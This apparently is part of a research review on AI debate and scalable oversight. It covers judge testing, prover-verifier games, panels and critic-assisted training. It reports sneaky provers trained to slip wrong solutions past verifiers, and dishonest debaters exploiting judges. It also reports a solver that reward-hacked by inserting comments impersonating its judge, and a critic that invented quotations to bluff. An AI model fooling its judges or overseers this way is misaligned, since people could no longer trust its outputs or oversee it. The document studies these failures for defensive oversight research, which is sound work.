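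| The judge is guessing | Abstention | Experiments on people |
| Judges make different mistakes | Panels | Experiments on people and models |
| A model learns to exploit the judge | A critic during training | Experiments on models |
| Neither debater can find the flaw | Prover-estimator debate | A mathematical proof |

### Telling experts what the listener knows

Hinds could not correct experts' predictions by giving them a list of common beginner problems. Information about the particular listener seems to work better. Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl (2004), in *Can Experts Benefit from Information about a Layperson's Knowledge*, paired 60 advanced computer science students, as experts, with 60 psychology and humanities students, who sent them six prepared questions, such as why a printer prints only one frame of a web page that has several.

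Some experts saw how well their listener had done on a test of computer and Internet knowledge, and how well the listener understood two technical terms related to the question. Others saw either no data or the data of a randomly chosen earlier participant. Afterwards the listeners answered the six questions themselves, for up to three points each.

| What the expert saw | Listener's average gain in points | Questions the listener sent back |
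|---|---|---|
| The listener's own data | 1.52 | 2.15 |
| No data | 0.99 | 4.35 |
| Someone else's data | 0.80 | 4.70 |

Data about someone other than the listener did not help, so the experts must have used the details in the display, not just taken it as a reminder that they were writing for a layperson. How they used the details is unclear. They wrote somewhat longer explanations for listeners who appeared to know less, but the correlation was weak.

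The gain in points is weaker evidence than the fall in the number of questions. Listeners whose experts saw the right data knew slightly less at the start, so they had more to learn. Their final scores averaged 1.97, compared with 1.66 for listeners whose experts saw no data, and in groups of 20 that difference could be due to chance.

Nückles, Wittwer and Renkl (2006), in *How to Make Instructional Explanations in Human Tutoring More Effective*, found a similar benefit in 30 pairs of psychology students. Tutors explained theories of depression and phobias to first-year students, and half the tutors saw what their student already knew. Both groups of students averaged 6.87 out of 10 on a multiple-choice test of the concepts. But when they had to explain new cases, such as how a woman developed a fear of flying, students whose tutors had seen this information earned 86% of the points, compared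 with 63% for the others. The students of the informed tutors also expressed about a quarter as many false beliefs.

Experts probably can't compensate for the curse of knowledge by assuming that every listener knows very little. Nückles and colleagues cite another of their experiments, in which listeners learned less when experts either underestimated or overestimated what the listeners knew.

None of the debate experiments described here gave debaters data on what the judge knew. Carro and colleagues asked judges about their beliefs beforehand but did not share the answers with the debaters. A dishonest debater could use such data to find where the judge is easiest to mislead. An honest AI debater might fail to use it. When Lee and colleagues told small AI tutors about different misconceptions, the tutors gave much the same lesson for each.

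### Testing the judge before the verdict

In the tutoring experiment, the benefit appeared on the new cases but not on the multiple-choice test, so a test for judges should ask them to apply what they have heard. In the flooded cellar case, someone could ask the judge whether the policy would also exclude rain that came in through a broken skylight on the same night. The correct answer is no, because clause 19 excludes only water from an overflowing river. A judge who thinks clause 19 cancels clause 4 altogether will say yes, and the honest debater can correct this mistake before the verdict.

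Without a test of the judge's understanding, the debater may not notice that the judge has misunderstood. Jucks, Brummernhenrich and colleagues report in *Diagnosis and repair* that people who give advice online share two weaknesses with tutors. They generally do not notice when a layperson's understanding differs from the facts, and when they do, they often just state the correct information without explaining the layperson's mistake. A test addresses only the first weakness.

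The debate experiments described here did not require judges to pass such a test, so its effect on verdicts is unknown. The test would also need an answer key. When nobody knows the answer to the main question, experimenters could test judges only on cases where both debaters agree on the answer. That would keep a dishonest debater from writing a test that judges could pass by applying a false rule, but the debaters might agree only on cases too easy to reveal a misunderstanding.

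### Training models to write checkable solutions

A model can also learn what others can follow by writing for a weaker model. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct, and a larger model, the prover, to write solutions in one of two roles. The prover was rewarded for correct solutions in the helpful role and for incorrect ones in the "sneaky" role. In both roles, its reward was higher if the verifier rated the solution as likely to be correct. The researchers then retrained the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including sneaky ones it had wrongly rated as correct, and repeated the cycle.

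The researchers also asked people to check solutions in limited time. When a prover was trained only to get the right answer, its solutions became hard for people to evaluate. When provers were trained with a verifier, people checked the helpful prover's solutions more accurately. They had not expected that making solutions easier for a small model to check would also make them easier for people to check.

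The same training made people less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's solutions, because its errors became subtler. The method therefore improves both honest and dishonest explanations, and developers who use it need to be sure the model stays in the helpful role. The method also requires problems with known answers, because the rewards depend on whether each solution is correct.

Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover solved fewer problems than a prover trained only for correctness, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the work between two models to avoid this loss. One finds the solution, and a separate "translator" learns to rewrite it in a form that a verifier can check. The rewriting did not reduce accuracy, but the researchers left a proper test on people for later work.

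### Feedback, written criteria and abstention

Practice with feedback has helped judges little so far. Revealing the correct answer after each question barely improved accuracy in Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, and feedback did not reduce the bias in the 1989 study of company earnings. In both cases, the feedback didn't explain why people were wrong. But jurors judged an expert's study better when a demonstration explained why each flaw mattered, so teaching judges to recognise particular flaws may be more promising.

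Court research gives some support for written criteria, since a checklist helped mock jurors understand DNA evidence. Debate judges could use a checklist to assess whether each debater answered the last objection and whether a key word kept its meaning throughout. However, debaters trained on the verdicts might learn to satisfy the checklist without becoming more honest.

Judges might also do better with more time, but they would then produce fewer verdicts for training. UK AISI lists this trade-off as an open question in its research agenda. It suggests that people should ideally decide both very easy and very hard cases quickly, and asks whether they can learn to do so when judging AI.

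Another option is to let judges abstain when they are unsure. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts with at least 75% confidence, 74% were right, almost the same share as with their stricter threshold of 85%. The verdicts below 85% confidence must have been right about 56% of the time, so discarding them loses little information. But abstention doesn't remove confident errors, and a quarter of the most confident verdicts were wrong.

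Letting judges abstain could also change how debaters behave in training. If neither side wins when the judge is unsure, a debater with a weak case has a reason to confuse the judge.

### Splitting a claim into small checks

Judges who cannot evaluate a whole argument may still be able to check parts of it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a mathematical analysis from September 2026, sets out when such checks justify accepting an AI system's claim. In its main example, an AI system claims that the conference schedule it wrote has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, for instance that Lee's keynote and Lee's panel do not overlap, picks one at random, and compares the times with the records. If the schedule violates any of the *J* requirements, this check has at least a 1 in *J* chance of finding a violation, whatever the AI system says.

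A false claim can survive a check in two ways. The check may look in the wrong place, so that the claim passes even though the person did everything right. The probability of this is at most *q*. The person may also carry out the check wrongly, for instance by misreading a time. The probability of carrying it out correctly is at least *c*. In the worst case, every check that the person gets wrong counts as a pass, so a false claim passes with a probability of at most

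1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

Each additional check lowers the chance that a false claim survives. However, because one failed check is enough to reject a claim, each check also gives the person another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. The AI system can cause the same mistake by giving an inadequate answer. A review therefore needs enough checks to catch false claims, but not so many that it rejects true ones.

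The analysis compares a long review with a short one for a claim about the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). The person could redo the whole multiplication, or they could multiply both sides of the equation by a random column of numbers, which takes much less arithmetic and exposes a wrong product at least half the time. The aim is to accept a false claim at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time.

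| Review | Chance of accepting a false claim | Chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | At most 6.2% | At least 93.8% |
| Five random checks | At most 3.3% | At least 91.1% |

The full multiplication would catch every false claim if the person never slipped, but *c* is only 0.938. For each small check, *q* is 0.5 and *c* is about 0.991, so a false claim survives all five with a probability of at most

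(1 − 0.991 × 0.5)⁵ ≈ 3.3%.

The small checks meet both targets, but the full multiplication misses one. The values of *c* are assumptions about how demanding each task is, not measurements. If the full multiplication were half as demanding, it would also meet both targets.

Splitting works badly when each check covers very little. In a schedule with 100 requirements and one conflict, a random check finds the conflict 1% of the time. An organiser who gets 90% of checks right would need more than 300 random checks to reach the 5% target. If the organiser's slips were independent, going through the whole list twice would be quicker.

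Many questions also have no complete list of possible errors to draw from. The organiser can write down every way a schedule might fail, but nobody can list every mistake someone might make in predicting how a court would treat a cellar flooded by both a drain and a river.

The analysis did not test whether people can do such checks reliably. It cites experiments from 2020 by Saunders and colleagues, in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their judgements of single steps varied widely and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

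In simulations, one language model, the verifier, questioned another. On the GPQA science questions, a verifier from Anthropic's small Haiku series accepted 15% of wrong initial answers and 67% of right ones without revision. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. Like an ordinary user questioning a chatbot, this verifier chose its own questions and did not run checks with a known chance of finding an error.

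### Panels of judges

If five judges are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently, a majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are. The probability of this is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 84%.

If they all make the same mistakes, it stays at 70%.

Real judges probably fall between these extremes. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, where most people find the wrong answer tempting. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, and a panel of five would be right about 79% of the time. On the tempting questions, though, the panel would be right only 16% of the time, compared with 30% for a single judge. A debater who learned to steer towards those questions would therefore do better against a panel than against a single judge.

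Carro and colleagues tested panels by combining the verdicts of people who had judged alone. Simple voting was right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. When they gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Most of this gain came from the debates, since individuals improved as well. Weighted voting itself added about 4 percentage points, the difference between 65.3% for weighted panels and about 61% for individuals who had read a debate. A small gain is to be expected from a small panel, since three independent judges who are each right 61% of the time would reach only about 66% by majority vote.

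Discussion did not improve accuracy in Carro and colleagues' study. After reading a debate, 63.0% of the participants in discussion groups were right, and after talking it over for three to ten minutes, 62.2% were. But in Salerno and colleagues' mock juries, discussion helped people tell a strong expert from a weak one once a lawyer had exposed the flaws. Carro and colleagues' groups were smaller, with two to four participants, and may have had less to resolve through discussion.

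Their panels of language models show the effect of shared errors more clearly. The researchers told some models to start with a false belief about the topic and others to start with a true one. Discussion lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven copies of the same model, but raised it from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven drawn from five different models. Members who disagreed with the majority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones in the panels of copies, but less often in the mixed panels. The researchers also gave the mixed panels more varied personas, so the benefit may not come from the different models alone. Increasing the panels from three members to seven made no reliable difference.

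### Adding a critic during training

A critic can also help while a model is learning from a judge's verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model's verdicts replace human ones. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems, using the less capable Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, which stayed the same throughout.

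The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that attacked the solution before the judge decided. The critic's reward was the remaining share. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver got 0.75 and the critic got 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

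Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit errors in its reward instead of doing the task. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

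The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. A solver rewarded for correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that solver and the one trained without a critic. With the critic, accuracy also stayed close to its peak. This stability is more useful than the small gain in peak accuracy, because developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

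These results depend on limiting the critic to 150 words or fewer. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will normally end in this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the players. But a word limit also leaves the critic less room to explain a subtle error, and this makes the problem worse if the critic already skips steps because it overestimates what the judge knows.

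Some simpler measures failed. A solver told to write in numbered steps reached a lower peak accuracy, then got worse quickly. Numbered steps are easier to read, but unlike the organiser's random checks, they have no known probability of exposing an error. Preliminary versions that allowed a draw did no better than training without a critic, which is a reason to be cautious about letting judges abstain during training.

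The researchers also weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its answer to fewer than fifty words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffing, for example by inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply kept the judge more accurate. An automatic check on quotations, like the one in the story experiments, might stop the critic from inventing them.

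Nobody has repeated this experiment with human judges. People would be unlikely to mistake a solver's comments for their own verdict, but they may share the judge's preference for length, since in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment longer explanations also raised people's confidence.
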